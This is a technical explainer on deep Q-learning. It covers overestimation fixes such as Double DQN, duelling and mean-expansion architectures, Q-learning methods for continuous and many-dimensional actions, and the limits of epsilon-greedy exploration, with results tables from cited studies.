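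The two networks in Double DQN aren't independent, because the target network is an older copy of the network being trained. Just after each copy the two are identical, so Double DQN is briefly the same as DQN.

Van Hasselt and colleagues tested Double DQN on the 49 games of the 2015 article, with DQN's settings unchanged. They also tuned a version for the harder human starts:

| Human-normalised score | DQN | Double DQN | Double DQN, tuned |
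|---|---|---|---|
| No-op starts, median | 93.5% | 114.7% | – |
| No-op starts, mean | 241% | 330% | – |
| Human starts, median | 47.5% | 88.4% | 116.7% |
| Human starts, mean | 122% | 273% | 475% |

The tuned version copied the target network every 30,000 steps instead of every 10,000, which reduces overestimation further. It also took fewer random actions in training and testing, and used a single bias shared by all the outputs. Less overestimation therefore can't be the only reason for its higher scores.

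In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, DQN's scores fell during training just as its value estimates rose sharply, while Double DQN stayed much more stable. This is good evidence that overestimation lowered DQN's scores in those games, because the two agents differed only in how they computed the target.

The effect varies widely by game. From no-op starts, Double DQN scored higher than DQN in 30 games and lower in 18, and both scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge. The score in Road Runner rose from 233% to 617%, but in Centipede it halved, from 8,309 points to 4,139. DQN played Pong optimally even though its values were slightly too high.

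Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, found that Double DQN still overestimated action values in 56 of 57 games, all except Montezuma's Revenge. Their alternative trains two sets of outputs on different batches, and each set evaluates the actions the other chooses. It reduced overestimation in 42 games and beat Double DQN in 47. Its human-normalised score, averaged over the middle half of the results, was 31% higher than Double DQN's.

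With two entirely separate networks, overestimation fell so far that the estimated values were often too low, and the score was only 23% above Double DQN's. Giving each network its own replay memory lowered the values further and made play much worse. Reducing overestimation doesn't guarantee better play, perhaps because two networks that share less also learn less from each other's data.

### Duelling networks

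A duelling network, the design introduced in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, deals with the problem that each action needs its own data. After the convolutional layers it splits into two streams. One outputs a single value V for the state, and the other outputs a number A for each action. The network combines them as

Q(s, a) = V(s) + A(s, a) − average of A(s, a′) over all actions a′

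Without the last term, many combinations of V and A could produce the same action values. For example, adding 10 to V and subtracting 10 from every A would leave the action values unchanged. Subtracting the average A prevents this and makes V the average action value. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* also tests subtracting the highest A, which makes V the value of the best action, but reports more stable training with the average.

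Every update now changes V, whichever action the agent took. In Enduro, the network can therefore learn that an open road is good without learning it separately for each joystick position. The A stream only has to represent the differences between actions, which matter mainly when another car is close.

Across 57 games, the duelling network had a median human-normalised score of 151.5%, compared with 132.6% for an ordinary network of about the same size trained in the same way. It scored higher than that network in 43 games. It also scored higher than van Hasselt's original Double DQN in 46 games (26 of the 30 with 18 actions and 20 of the 27 with fewer). This fits the corridor result, although the difference between the two groups of games is modest and games with 18 actions may also differ in other ways. The duelling network did much worse in Freeway, which has three actions, scoring 0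 where Double DQN had scored 33.

*Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions* (Nagarajan, Daley and colleagues, 2026) found that a duelling network no longer beat DQN when both used the Adam optimiser and a plain squared error. All the agents could choose from all 18 actions in every game, so many games had redundant actions, which is when duelling should help most. The researchers suggest that the earlier gain may have depended on the older training settings, but they did not tune the duelling network extensively.

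### The mean-expansion layer

Nagarajan and colleagues get the same kind of sharing without a second stream. Their *mean-expansion layer* comes after the usual output layer and has no weights to learn. It takes one number z per action, n numbers in all, and adds a multiple k of their average to each:

Q(s, a) = z(s, a) + k × average of z(s, a′) over all actions a′

For two actions with k = 2 and z = (3, 1), the average of z is 2 and the layer adds 4 to both numbers, giving action values of 7 and 5. The rest of the network only has to produce 3 and 1. Networks usually start with outputs near zero and change them in small steps, so they can reach these smaller numbers sooner. Nagarajan and colleagues normally set k to the number of actions, n.

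A simple calculation shows how the methods spread an update. Suppose a table stores z, or V and A, separately for each state, and ordinary Q-learning would raise the value of the action taken by 1 unit. With 18 actions, the same error and step size change the values as follows:

| Method | Action taken | Every other action |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 1 | 0 |
| Duelling | 1.94 | 0.94 |
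| Mean expansion, k = 1 | 1.17 | 0.17 |
| Mean expansion, k = 18 | 21 | 20 |

When k = n, almost all of the update goes to the level that the actions share. The total movement is also much larger, so the layer needs smaller steps when k is large. In a full network, Adam should offset part of this increase by rescaling the steps.

Nagarajan and colleagues first tested the idea with a table of Q-values on a 5 × 5 grid, where a quarter of the moves were in a random direction. For most values of k, the agent reached the goal over 20% more often than ordinary Q-learning did in the first 1,000 steps. The advantage then shrank as both methods mastered the task.

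They then added the layer to DQN and trained it on 57 Atari games, five times each. The modified DQN reached the original's best overall score after just under 20 million decisions, 40% of the full training run, and finished clearly ahead of both the original and the duelling network. Adding the layer to the stronger IQN also helped, though less. The modified IQN matched the original IQN's best score after 33.75 million decisions. With k = 1, the layer sped up early learning in DQN but improved later scores only modestly.

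Overestimation fell in every game, and in some games the values became too low. The gap between the values of the best and second-best actions, relative to the average value, widened in most games. Nagarajan and colleagues can't fully explain either effect, but they suggest that spreading each error over all the actions may keep any single estimate from rising far above the rest.

Regularised duelling, which keeps the two streams but penalises large outputs instead of subtracting an average, scored higher than the mean-expansion layer in the test. However, it needs extra parameters and a change to the loss, whereas the layer takes about a dozen lines of code.

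Neither duelling nor the mean-expansion layer represents which actions resemble each other, so trying 10° of steering raises the values of 15° and −40° equally. With k = n and 2,187 actions, the table calculation gives the mean-expansion layer an update more than 2,000 times the ordinary size. Nagarajan and colleagues warn that k = n may be unstable with many actions and recommend k = 1. That is safer, but each update would then raise the other actions' values by only about 0.1% of the ordinary step.

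### Overestimation with longer lists

Double Q-learning, the table method behind Double DQN, can also get worse as the list grows. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning*, tested it on a problem with one state and up to 80 actions. Every action has an average reward of 0 and a standard deviation of 10, so the true value of every action is 0. After training, the highest estimates were:

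| Actions | Q-learning | Double Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 24.6 | −27.4 |
| 40 | 32.8 | −40.2 |
| 60 | 36.7 | −48.9 |
| 80 | 39.6 | −53.5 |

Double Q-learning's errors were larger than Q-learning's, but in the opposite direction. Using two independent estimates is supposed to remove the bias when all actions are equally good. The errors probably remained because the agent also uses its estimates to decide which actions to try. It tends to abandon an action after a few bad rewards, so estimates that are too low rarely get corrected.

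Li and colleagues propose a compromise between Q-learning and Double Q-learning. Their method finds the K actions with the highest values in one table, then uses the highest value for any of those actions in the other table. With K = 1 this is Double Q-learning, and with K equal to the number of actions it has an upward bias like Q-learning's. The best K was 3 for 20 actions and 6 for 80, and with 80 actions it brought the estimate to −0.6. In a real task nobody knows the true value in advance, so K becomes another setting to tune.

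Li and colleagues also tested a neural-network version on six small games, multiplying the number of actions by 20 or 40 to simulate a long list. It beat eight other methods in every game, but they chose the best K for each game after trying seven values. In a simplified version of Asterix, K = 3 scored 8.60 and K = 2 only 0.98. Ordinary DQN, despite its upward bias, scored 5.61 there, higher than Double DQN's 3.47.

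## Q-learning with many or continuous actions

The Q-learning target, r + γ max Q(s′, a′), requires only the highest value available in the next state, not a list of actions. DQN finds that value by comparing its outputs, so it needs one output per action. A program that can find or approximate the highest value over a continuous range another way can keep the replay memory, the target network and the off-policy update.

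Researchers have tried four ways to find the highest-valued action when there are too many to compare one by one. They train a second network to output the best action, restrict the value function to a form whose maximum is easy to compute, search among sampled actions, or maximise over each part of the action separately.

### Training an actor to find the best action

Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), the method of Lillicrap and colleagues, is an actor-critic method. The critic takes a state and an action as input and returns one value, Q(s, a; θ). The actor takes a state and outputs an action, μ(s; φ), with one number per joint, so a seven-joint arm needs seven outputs. The actor's choice replaces the maximum in the Q-learning target:

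target = r + γ Q(s′, μ(s′; φ⁻); θ⁻)

As in DQN, the minus signs mark the weights of older copies. The critic learns by regression towards this target. The actor learns by following the critic's slope uphill, with weight changes proportional to

∇Q(s, a; θ) × ∇μ(s; φ)

The first factor is the slope of the critic's value with respect to the action, measured at the actor's current choice. The second is how the action changes with the actor's weights. If the critic values a steering action a at 5 − (a − 0.6)² and the actor outputs 0.2, the slope is 0.8. If each update moves the output by 0.1 times the slope, the output rises to 0.28, then 0.344, and is within 0.005 of the best action, 0.6, after 20 updates.

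The critic takes the action as an input, so similar actions give it similar inputs. Data on steering by 10° therefore also help it estimate the value of steering by 15°. DQN doesn't share data between similar actions in this way because it has a separate output for each action.

Van de Wiele, Warde-Farley and colleagues (2020) note in *Q-Learning in Enormous Action Spaces via Amortized Approximate Maximization* that DDPG can be seen as Q-learning with the actor as an approximate maximiser. On that reading, DDPG shows that continuous actions are a problem for DQN's output layer, not for Q-learning itself.

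DDPG keeps a replay memory of a million transitions, but it moves the target copies slightly at every update instead of replacing them at intervals:

θ⁻ ← 0.001 θ + 0.999 θ⁻

If θ suddenly changed and then stayed put, the copy would cover half the distance in about 700 updates.

Lillicrap and colleagues scored DDPG on a scale where random actions get 0 and a planner with full access to the simulated physics gets 1. When a seven-joint arm had to reach a fixed target, DDPG averaged 0.585 over five runs, and its best run scored 0.943. An earlier version without target networks averaged 0.204 on the same task. When a seven-joint arm had to hit a ball with a hockey stick, DDPG averaged 0.303, although its best run beat the planner with 1.735. In a racing game, some runs learned to complete a lap and others learned nothing sensible.

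DDPG solved nearly all of its tasks within 2.5 million steps, a twentieth of the number DQN used on each Atari game. The comparison favors DDPG because its physical tasks gave a reward at every step.

The actor is a second network that has to learn from the critic while the critic is still changing. It also follows the gradient of the critic's values, so it may find only a local maximum. If those values had a low peak at an action of −0.5 and a high one at 0.6, an actor that started near −0.5 could stay there. TD3, a widely used successor, makes training more stable by updating the actor less often and using the lower of two critics' estimates, but its actor still follows the gradient and can get stuck in the same way.

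### Value functions with an easy maximum

An agent doesn't need an actor if it can read the best action off the value function. In 2016 Gu and colleagues proposed normalised advantage functions (NAF), which make the value a quadratic function of the action. For a single joint, such a function has the form

Q(s, a) = V(s) − k(s) (a − m(s))², with k(s) > 0

The network outputs V, k and m for each state. The term containing k and m can only subtract from V, so the maximum Q-value is V and the best action is m. With several joints, k becomes a matrix that can also represent interactions between pairs of joints.

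A quadratic is limited because it has only one peak. Suppose a car must swerve around an obstacle, and swerving fully left (−1) or fully right (1) is worth 1 while going straight (0) is worth 0. The closest fit of this form to those three points is almost flat at 2/3, so it gives nearly the same value to swerving and to hitting the obstacle.

Korkmaz, Bhuwania and colleagues (2025), in *Actor-Free Continuous Control via Structurally Maximizable Q-Functions*, allow several peaks. For each state, their method, Q3C, outputs N *control points*, which are actions aᵢ with values Qᵢ. The value of any other action is a weighted average of theirs:

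Q(s, a) = Σ wᵢ Qᵢ / Σ wᵢ

wᵢ = 1 / ( |a − aᵢ|² + c (Qmax − Qᵢ) )

Qmax is the highest of the Qᵢ, and c is a smoothing constant. A weighted average can't exceed its largest member, so no action can be worth more than Qmax. As the action a approaches the best control point, that point's weight grows without limit and the average approaches Qmax. The best action is therefore always a control point, and finding it requires comparing only N numbers.

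In the obstacle example, with control points at −1, 0 and 1, values of 1, 0 and 0.8, and c = 0.1, the best action is −1. At a = 0.5, the weights are 0.44, 2.86 and 3.70, which give a value of 0.49. The function has a peak on each side and a dip in the middle.

The basic idea dates from 1993, but early attempts to combine it with deep networks worked poorly. Q3C normally uses 20 control points and averages only the 10 with the largest weights. It computes each point's value from the action itself, so that two nearly identical points can't have very different values. It also adds a loss that pushes the points apart. Without that loss, the score on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, fell from 9,469 to 5,283.

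Korkmaz and colleagues trained each method ten times. In the restricted tasks below, only actions inside certain regions have any effect, which gives the value function many separate peaks.

| Task | TD3 | NAF | Q3C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,113 | 501 | 3,206 |
| HalfCheetah | 9,985 | 3,532 | 9,469 |
| Ant | 5,168 | −18 | 3,698 |
| Restricted inverted pendulum | 783 | 910 | 1,000 |
| Restricted Hopper | 1,407 | 462 | 1,974 |
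| Restricted HalfCheetah | 2,277 | 4,867 | 4,358 |

Q3C performed about as well as TD3 on Hopper and HalfCheetah and clearly worse on Ant. It beat TD3 on all three restricted tasks, as expected if TD3's actor gets stuck on low peaks of the Q-function, though scores on those tasks varied a lot between runs. NAF was far behind on the ordinary tasks but had the highest average on restricted HalfCheetah, so a Q-function with a single peak is sometimes enough. Korkmaz and colleagues concede that NAF may do better with other settings.

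Removing the actor didn't make Q3C faster on the ordinary tasks. Q3C took 58 minutes to reach a good score on Hopper, compared with 33 for TD3, because the interpolation takes more time than removing the actor saves. But Q3C matched TD3 on a simulated hand with 26 action dimensions, using 70 control points.

### Searching among sampled actions

A third approach puts no restriction on the shape of Q and looks for a good action by trial. QT-Opt, which Kalashnikov and colleagues introduced in 2018 for robot grasping, uses the *cross-entropy method*. It draws K random actions, keeps the L with the highest estimated values, fits a bell curve to those and draws the next K from it:

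mean ← average of the best L actions

variance ← variance of the best L actions

After a few rounds, the agent uses the best action found, a*, both as its move and in the target r + γ Q(s′, a*). Van de Wiele and colleagues tested a version with K = 100, L = 10 and three rounds, so each choice requires around 300 evaluations of the critic, although a graphics processor can do each round's evaluations together.

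Van de Wiele and colleagues report that this search works very well with up to six action dimensions. With more, the first samples become uninformative. Suppose a good action only requires every joint to push in the right direction. With seven joints, 100 random samples have a 54% chance of including at least one good action, but with 21 joints the chance is about 0.005%. Later rounds can improve on a partly correct sample, but the first samples give them little information to use. QT-Opt largely failed to learn to make a simulated humanoid with 21 action dimensions stand, walk or run.

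Amortised Q-learning (AQL), Van de Wiele and colleagues' own method, learns where to search. A second network outputs a *proposal distribution* μ(a | s), which gives promising actions a higher probability. The agent draws some actions from μ and others uniformly, and a* is the one with the highest estimated value. The proposal network then learns to make that action more likely by minimising

−log μ(a* | s) − λ H(μ)

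H is the entropy, a measure of how spread out the distribution is, and λ sets its weight. The entropy term stops μ from settling on one action too early. Unlike DDPG, AQL does not use the slope of Q with respect to the action, so it also works for discrete actions.

If μ assigns probability p to the best action, the chance of drawing that action at least once in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 5% and n = 100, this is 99.4%. With 500 uniform draws from 3,528 actions, the chance of including the best one is only 13%.

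That list comes from AQL's test in DeepMind Lab, a three-dimensional maze environment. The full set of actions combined seven horizontal and seven vertical rotations with movement, firing, jumping and crouching:

7² × 3² × 2³ = 3,528

Researchers usually pick a short list of actions by hand, in this case 11. On two exploration tasks, AQL with 3,528 actions ended with a higher score than exact Q-learning with either the short list or the same 3,528 actions. The longer list helped because the agent could, for instance, step sideways and forwards at once, and so moved through the mazes more efficiently. It is less clear why AQL beat exact Q-learning on the same long list. Van de Wiele and colleagues suggest that occasionally missing the highest-valued action may help exploration or reduce overestimation.

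Exact Q-learning took about ten times as long with the long list of actions because its network took the action as an input and had to evaluate each one separately. DQN's network outputs the values of all actions in one pass, which would have avoided most of the extra time.

On the humanoid tasks, AQL with five settings per action dimension learned policies competitive with a distributed version of DDPG. A version of AQL that proposed continuous values failed on these tasks, an early sign that discretisation can help.

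### One group of outputs per joint

Splitting the action into its dimensions keeps DQN's output layer and discretisation but avoids exponential growth in the number of outputs. For seven joints with three settings each, the 21 outputs need 10,773 parameters with DQN's 512-unit layer, compared with 1.1 million for a separate output for each of the 2,187 combinations.

Tavakoli, Pardo and Kormushev (2018), in *Action Branching Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave each joint d its own branch on top of shared layers. As in a duelling network, all branches share one state value V:

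Q_d(s, a_d) = V(s) + A_d(s, a_d) − average of A_d(s, a′_d) over the settings of joint d

The target averages the value of each branch's best setting in the next state, and every branch learns towards the same target. On a simulated humanoid with 17 joints and 33 settings each, the network had 561 outputs instead of 6.5 × 10²⁵ and clearly outscored DDPG. On simpler tasks DDPG did as well or better. When each joint had a separate network instead of shared layers, performance dropped quickly as the number of joints grew.

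Tavakoli and colleagues also tried the full list of actions wherever they could, which tests Lillicrap and colleagues' view that 2,187 actions would be too many. An ordinary duelling network did very well with 289 actions. With 625 it started slowly but ended ahead of the branching network. It learned poorly with 3,125 and, on a different task, was ineffective with 4,913. The full list was better while it was short enough to learn, but it stopped working somewhere between 625 and 3,125 actions, a range that includes 2,187.

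Seyde, Werner and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Continuous Control via Q-Learning*, simplified the design further. Their decoupled Q-network (DecQN) has no branches above the shared layers, only a group of outputs for each of the M joints. The value of a whole action is the average of one output per joint:

Q(s, a) = (1/M) Σ Q_j(s, a_j)

Raising any term raises the average, so the best action consists of the best setting for each joint. The target is

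target = r + γ (1/M) Σ max Q_j(s′, a′_j)

DecQN trains the average of the joints' outputs towards the target, whereas action branching trains each output towards it separately. Suppose two joints' outputs are 5 and 7 and the target is 6. Action branching would move both outputs towards 6, but DecQN would leave them unchanged because their average is already 6. Seyde and colleagues found that training the average worked better, especially with many joints or finely spaced settings.

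### What the joints lose in coordination

An average of separate terms can't represent every pattern of values. Suppose two robot arms hold a tray. Raising both or lowering both is worth 1, and moving them in opposite directions is worth −1. Under DecQN's formula, the values must satisfy

Q(up, up) + Q(down, down) = Q(up, down) + Q(down, up)

because both sides contain the same four outputs. The true sums are 2 and −2. If all four combinations are equally common in the data, the closest fit gives every combination a value of 0, and the agent has no reason to keep the tray level. A DQN with four outputs would have no difficulty.

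For seven joints with three settings each, a full list of action values can represent 2,187 independent values in each state, while the 21 outputs can represent only 15. This is because adding a constant to all of one joint's outputs and subtracting it from all of another's doesn't change the value of any combined action.

Seyde and colleagues studied a game much like the tray example. Two players must choose matching actions and lose points for opposite ones. When the game lasted one step and the penalty was high, DecQN couldn't solve it consistently. It succeeded when the actions accelerated a moving point and the game lasted 1,000 steps. This is because every output depends on the whole state, including the velocity. If the tray is already rising, both arms' outputs can be highest for "up".

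DecQN can also solve a task without getting all the values right. In a two-step game, its estimates were wrong when it learned from purely random play, but when only half its actions were random, it learned accurate values around the best policy and solved the game. However, the joints can't coordinate through the state when they must match at a single moment and nothing in the state indicates which way to go.

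### How well coarse control works

Despite this limitation, DecQN performed about as well as leading actor-critic methods on many simulated tasks. When it received joint positions and velocities directly, it used three settings per joint: full force in either direction, and zero. When it learned from images, it used only the two full-force settings. In both cases it explored with a constant ε of 0.1.

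Seyde and colleagues compared DecQN with two actor-critic methods, DMPO and D4PG, a descendant of DDPG. They trained DecQN ten times per task, with the same settings throughout. DecQN was competitive and sometimes better, including on a simulated dog with 38 action dimensions. DecQN needs 114 outputs for the dog, whereas one output for every combination of actions would require about 1.4 × 10¹⁸. An ordinary DQN performed similarly on small tasks but ran out of memory on large ones.

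When trained from images, DecQN was competitive on several tasks with two leading methods, DrQ-v2 (an actor-critic method) and Dreamer-v2 (which learns a model of the environment), but it was weaker on the humanoid. A cycle of data collection and training took 10.0 seconds for DecQN, 10.7 for DrQ-v2 and 29.0 for Dreamer-v2.

These results are strong evidence that continuous control does not need continuous actions or an actor. DecQN also used improvements to DQN from Rainbow, such as Double DQN's target and prioritised replay, which replays surprising transitions more often. Removing any one of them made little difference to final scores on most tasks, though Double DQN's target and prioritised replay helped on the humanoid.

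One reason is that the tasks suit extreme actions. Control theorists have known since the 1950s that the fastest way to move many systems is *bang-bang* control, which always pushes as hard as possible in one direction or the other. For example, a cart covers a distance in the least time by accelerating fully and then braking fully. Inertia also smooths out forces. If a motor pushes forwards 65% of the time and backwards 35%, the average push is 30% of full force, and a heavy limb mostly responds to the average.

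The tasks may also need little coordination within a single step. Seyde and colleagues show that if the reward is the sum of separate contributions from each joint, a sum of outputs can fit a given set of targets exactly. In many robot simulations, the motors' effects on the next state add together, and the reward depends roughly linearly on that state. DecQN's success therefore partly reflects the standard benchmarks, and Seyde and colleagues present DecQN as a simple baseline rather than the best method for every task.

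### When coarse control is too rough

Extreme actions waste energy and wear out machinery, which most benchmark scores ignore. Seyde, Werner and colleagues (2024), in *Growing Q-Networks*, therefore subtracted a penalty for effort from the reward:

reward = task reward − c Σ a_j²

Each a_j lies between −1 and 1, and c was 0.1 or 0.5. With c = 0.5, holding one joint at 30% of full force gives a penalty of 0.045 per step. Switching between the extremes to produce the same average force raises the penalty to 0.5, about 11 times as much. An agent with only the two extremes can't reduce the penalty, because a_j² is always 1. On a humanoid with 21 action dimensions, its penalty would be 10.5 per step, while the task reward is at most 1.

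How finely each action should be divided also depends on what it controls. A force changes a limb's speed gradually, but a command that sets the speed directly can make the limb jerk. Seyde and colleagues used three settings per dimension for a simulated robot arm under speed control, with no penalty for effort. When they later added the penalty on the same kind of task, an agent that started with only the two extreme settings did badly at first, and did well only after it moved on to finer ones. They used 31 settings for a simulated four-legged robot whose actions were target positions for its joints.

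Starting with fine settings makes exploration harder because the agent has more options to try. A *growing Q-network* begins with two settings per joint and increases to 3, 5 and finally 9 during training. The network has all nine outputs per joint from the beginning, but the agent chooses only among the settings in use, and the target takes its maximum over those same settings. In the adaptive version, the agent adds settings when its score stops improving.

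On penalised tasks, growing networks achieved better final scores than a DecQN fixed at two settings and explored better than one fixed at nine. They were competitive with D4PG and DMPO, with a noticeable advantage on some humanoid tasks. A larger penalty made their movements smoother with little loss in task performance, and the movements were at least as smooth as D4PG's. On the speed-controlled arm, a network that grew from 9 to 65 settings outperformed one fixed at nine and performed about as well as D4PG.

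Overestimation became a problem for the method on models of human muscles and bones with 39 action dimensions, so Seyde and colleagues had to enlarge the network from 512 to 2,048 units per layer and lower the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95. Although control is smooth after training, epsilon-greedy exploration still produces sudden random movements during training.

### Does it matter where the finer settings go?

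Growing Q-networks add new settings evenly across the range. *Selective Growing Q-Networks (SGQN)* (Nooranbakht, Basiri Azad and Bödecker, October 2026) instead adds them only next to settings with high estimated values and removes settings with low ones. SGQN had the highest average score on four of eight simulated tasks. It scored 788 on Cheetah Run and 924 on Quadruped Walk, compared with 603 and 739 for the growing Q-network.

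Nooranbakht and colleagues then changed one part of SGQN at a time:

| Version | Fish Swim | Hopper Hop | Quadruped Walk | Walker Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full SGQN | 718 | 254 | 927 | 713 |
| New settings added everywhere | 718 | 254 | 926 | 713 |
| No settings removed | 726 | 255 | 928 | 710 |
| All nine settings from the start | 722 | 252 | 818 | 684 |
| Softmax instead of epsilon-greedy | 508 | 0 | 250 | 547 |

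SGQN's rule for choosing where to add settings made no difference, because every setting passed it. The rule added a setting next to any existing one whose value was above 85% of the highest, but the values of a joint's nine settings typically differed by only 0.5% to 2.9% of their average. Each joint therefore always went from three settings to seven and then nine. DQN's values are similarly close together, and in Seaquest the gap between the best two actions was tiny.

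Starting with few settings helped, mainly by preventing occasional failed runs. Replacing epsilon-greedy with softmax, which picks higher-valued settings more often, mattered most. With values this close, softmax picks almost at random unless its temperature, the parameter that controls its randomness, is very low. Nooranbakht and colleagues didn't tune the temperature.

It is unclear why SGQN beat the growing Q-network. SGQN made eight times as many training updates per step, lowered ε during training and used a different network, and no experiment tested these differences separately.

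Their results for DecQN are harder to reconcile with the 2022 study. With three fixed settings and no tuning, it scored only 172 on Cheetah Run and 1 on Hopper Hop. The growing Q-network did far better with the same network and number of updates, so neither can fully explain DecQN's low scores. Nooranbakht and colleagues did not investigate further. An unexplained failure in one implementation doesn't overturn results from ten runs per task, but it suggests that DecQN is harder to reproduce than its simplicity implies.

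### Atari with a continuous joystick

Continuous-control methods and DQN are hard to compare because they are usually tested on different tasks. The Continuous Arcade Learning Environment (CALE; Farebrother and Castro, 2024) gives the Atari games a continuous joystick so that both can be tested on the same games. An action consists of three numbers: how far the stick moves from the centre (0 to 1), its angle (−π to π), and the fire button (0 to 1). A threshold, normally 0.5, then converts these numbers into one of the console's 18 joystick events. At 0.9 the diagonals become impossible, because no point within the stick's circle is that far along both axes.

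The games don't change, so the continuous joystick offers no finer control. A small movement of the stick usually has no effect, but one that crosses a threshold triggers a different event. This is difficult for an actor that learns by following the gradient of the action values, since the true values are flat almost everywhere and jump at the thresholds.

Farebrother and Castro tested *soft actor-critic* (SAC), whose actor outputs a bell curve from which the agent draws its actions. Training rewards the actor for varied actions as well as for scoring. After 200 million frames per game with sticky actions, SAC performed far below DQN overall. Among the ten games they show separately, SAC beat DQN in Asteroids, Bowling and Centipede, roughly matched it in Asterix, Boxing, Ms. Pac-Man and Pong, and did worse in Bank Heist, Breakout and Space Invaders.

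The gap between DQN and SAC is weak evidence that discrete actions are better for Atari. Farebrother and Castro think the most likely reason for it is that researchers had tuned DQN for these games, while nobody had tuned SAC for CALE. SAC also started with a bias towards moving right, because its initial outputs put the joystick at an angle of 0.

DQN could also use the minimal action sets, which aren't available in CALE. In Breakout, DQN chose among four actions, while SAC could trigger nearly all 18 events. But this advantage doesn't explain the pattern of wins and losses. Bowling, Pong and Space Invaders all have minimal sets of six actions, and SAC beat DQN in Bowling, tied in Pong and lost in Space Invaders.

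Farebrother and Castro also ran a version of SAC with discrete actions on the ordinary Atari environment. It scored even lower than SAC with the continuous joystick, so much of SAC's deficit probably comes from the algorithm or its settings rather than from continuous actions.

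## Where epsilon-greedy exploration succeeds and fails

Under the epsilon-greedy rule, the agent takes a random action and then usually returns to the action it values most. This is enough to find rewards close to its current behavior. A reward that requires many unusual actions in a row is much harder to find, because the probabilities of the individual actions multiply, making the full sequence very unlikely.

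### Ten right actions in a row

Take a chain of ten states with two actions in each. One action leads to the next state and the other ends the episode. Only the tenth right action earns a reward, and which action is right varies from state to state without any pattern. An agent that always acts at random succeeds with probability

(1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024

Epsilon-greedy play can do far worse. Suppose ε is 0.1 and the greedy action is wrong in every state. The agent then takes the right action only when a random pick happens to land on it, which has a probability of 0.05 each time:

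0.05¹⁰ ≈ 1/10,000,000,000,000

The chance of reaching the end of the chain is one in ten trillion if the greedy action is wrong in all ten states. This could happen if the agent got a reward of 0.01 for leaving the chain and 1 for reaching the end, since it would soon learn to leave at once. If the greedy action were right in five of the ten states, the chance would be about one in four million.

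DQN would probably still solve this chain, because its released code makes the first 50,000 decisions entirely at random. Random episodes last two decisions on average, so the agent would play about 25,000 of them and succeed about 24 times. DQN would almost certainly fail on a chain of 30 states, since random play succeeds only once in a billion episodes.

Theorists call such a chain a *combination lock*. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) uses it to show how much harder exploration becomes when actions have lasting consequences. In a *bandit* problem, where the agent faces the same choice repeatedly, epsilon-greedy is only slower than the best methods. Its *regret*, the total reward it loses compared with the best policy, grows like T^(2/3) over T rounds, while theirs grows like √T. Ignoring constants, that is 10,000 versus 1,000 after a million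 rounds. On a combination lock, epsilon-greedy's regret grows exponentially with the length of the chain.

Failed attempts don't help either. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (2018) points out that a Q-learning agent starting with a table of zeros changes none of its values until it gets the whole sequence right.

A neural network can make the chain problem easier by accident, because it tends to generalise from one state to another and so easily comes to prefer one action throughout. In the standard version of the chain, the right action is the same in every state, and *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* (2017) found that epsilon-greedy solved it. The paper's own exploration methods still did better, especially on longer chains.

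### Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player searches a labyrinth of rooms for keys and treasure. The first reward is a key. To reach it, the player has to climb down two ladders, cross the room, jump over a monster and climb another ladder, as Hosu and Rebedea (2016) describe in *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay*. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* puts this at about 70 decisions. With 18 actions, the chance that random play produces one particular sequence of that length is

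(1/18)⁷⁰ ≈ 10⁻⁸⁸

Many different sequences reach the key, though, because several joystick events often have the same effect and the player can usually wait a moment without harm. The chance of reaching it would be about 1 in 10²¹ if half the actions were good enough at each decision, but about 1 in 1,600 if nine in ten were. The number of decisions alone is therefore a poor measure of how hard the key is to find. DQN's score of 0 in 2015, after 50 million decisions, is better evidence of the difficulty.

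Private Eye, a detective game, has even longer gaps. Reaching the gun, an important item in the case, takes about 600 decisions. Even if nine in ten actions were good enough, random play would succeed about once in 3 × 10²⁷ attempts. The distance also makes learning harder once the agent has found the gun, because DQN discounts a reward 600 decisions away to 0.2% of its value.

Hosu and Rebedea mention another obstacle, that both games let the player stand still without losing points. In Breakout or Pong, an idle player soon misses the ball, so the agent learns to avoid doing nothing. A person new to Montezuma's Revenge explores less blindly than the agent, and on a ladder presses only "up" and "down".

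### When random steps are enough

Dann, Mansour and colleagues (2022), in *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, worked out how long epsilon-greedy takes in different kinds of problem. Their measure is the *myopic exploration gap*, α. Suppose the agent's greedy policy earns V on average and another policy earns V′. For a problem small enough for a table,

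α = (V′ − V) / √c

Here c ≥ 1 is large enough that neither policy takes any action in any state more than c times as often as the exploring agent does. The gap is the largest α that any other policy gives. It is large when a much better policy is close to what the agent already does.

Dann and colleagues proved that the number of episodes the agent spends on poor policies grows at most in proportion to 1/α², apart from factors for episode length and problem complexity. They also proved that some problems require that many. In the ten-state chain where the greedy action is wrong in every state and the final reward is 1, the best policy always reaches the end, and the exploring agent does so with probability 0.05¹⁰. So c is 20¹⁰ and 1/α² is about ten trillion, the same figure as before.

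Intermediate rewards can change the result greatly. In one example, an agent on a grid has to walk 13 steps to a goal without a detour. With four moves and ε = 0.1, 1/α² can be as high as 3 × 10²¹. If the agent also finds a small reward every three steps along the path, 1/α² is at most about 43 million, because changing three actions is always enough to earn more reward. But if the small rewards lead away from the goal, the agent learns to follow them into a corner and then needs an exponential number of episodes to discover the goal.

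Epsilon-greedy also works well when actions have little influence on the next state, because every policy then visits mostly the same states. Rewards for partial progress may help explain how DecQN learned to control simulated robots with a constant ε of 0.1.

### The effective horizon

Dann and colleagues' gap is difficult to calculate for a real game. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, built a collection of 155 deterministic environments small enough for a computer to list every state. The collection includes short versions of 67 Atari games, and its episodes last 10 to 200 steps.

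They first calculated the action values of a policy that always plays at random. In 104 of the 155 environments, an agent that always takes the action with the highest of these values plays optimally. This is surprising because the values assume that every later move will be random, but a better position often remains better even when later moves are bad.

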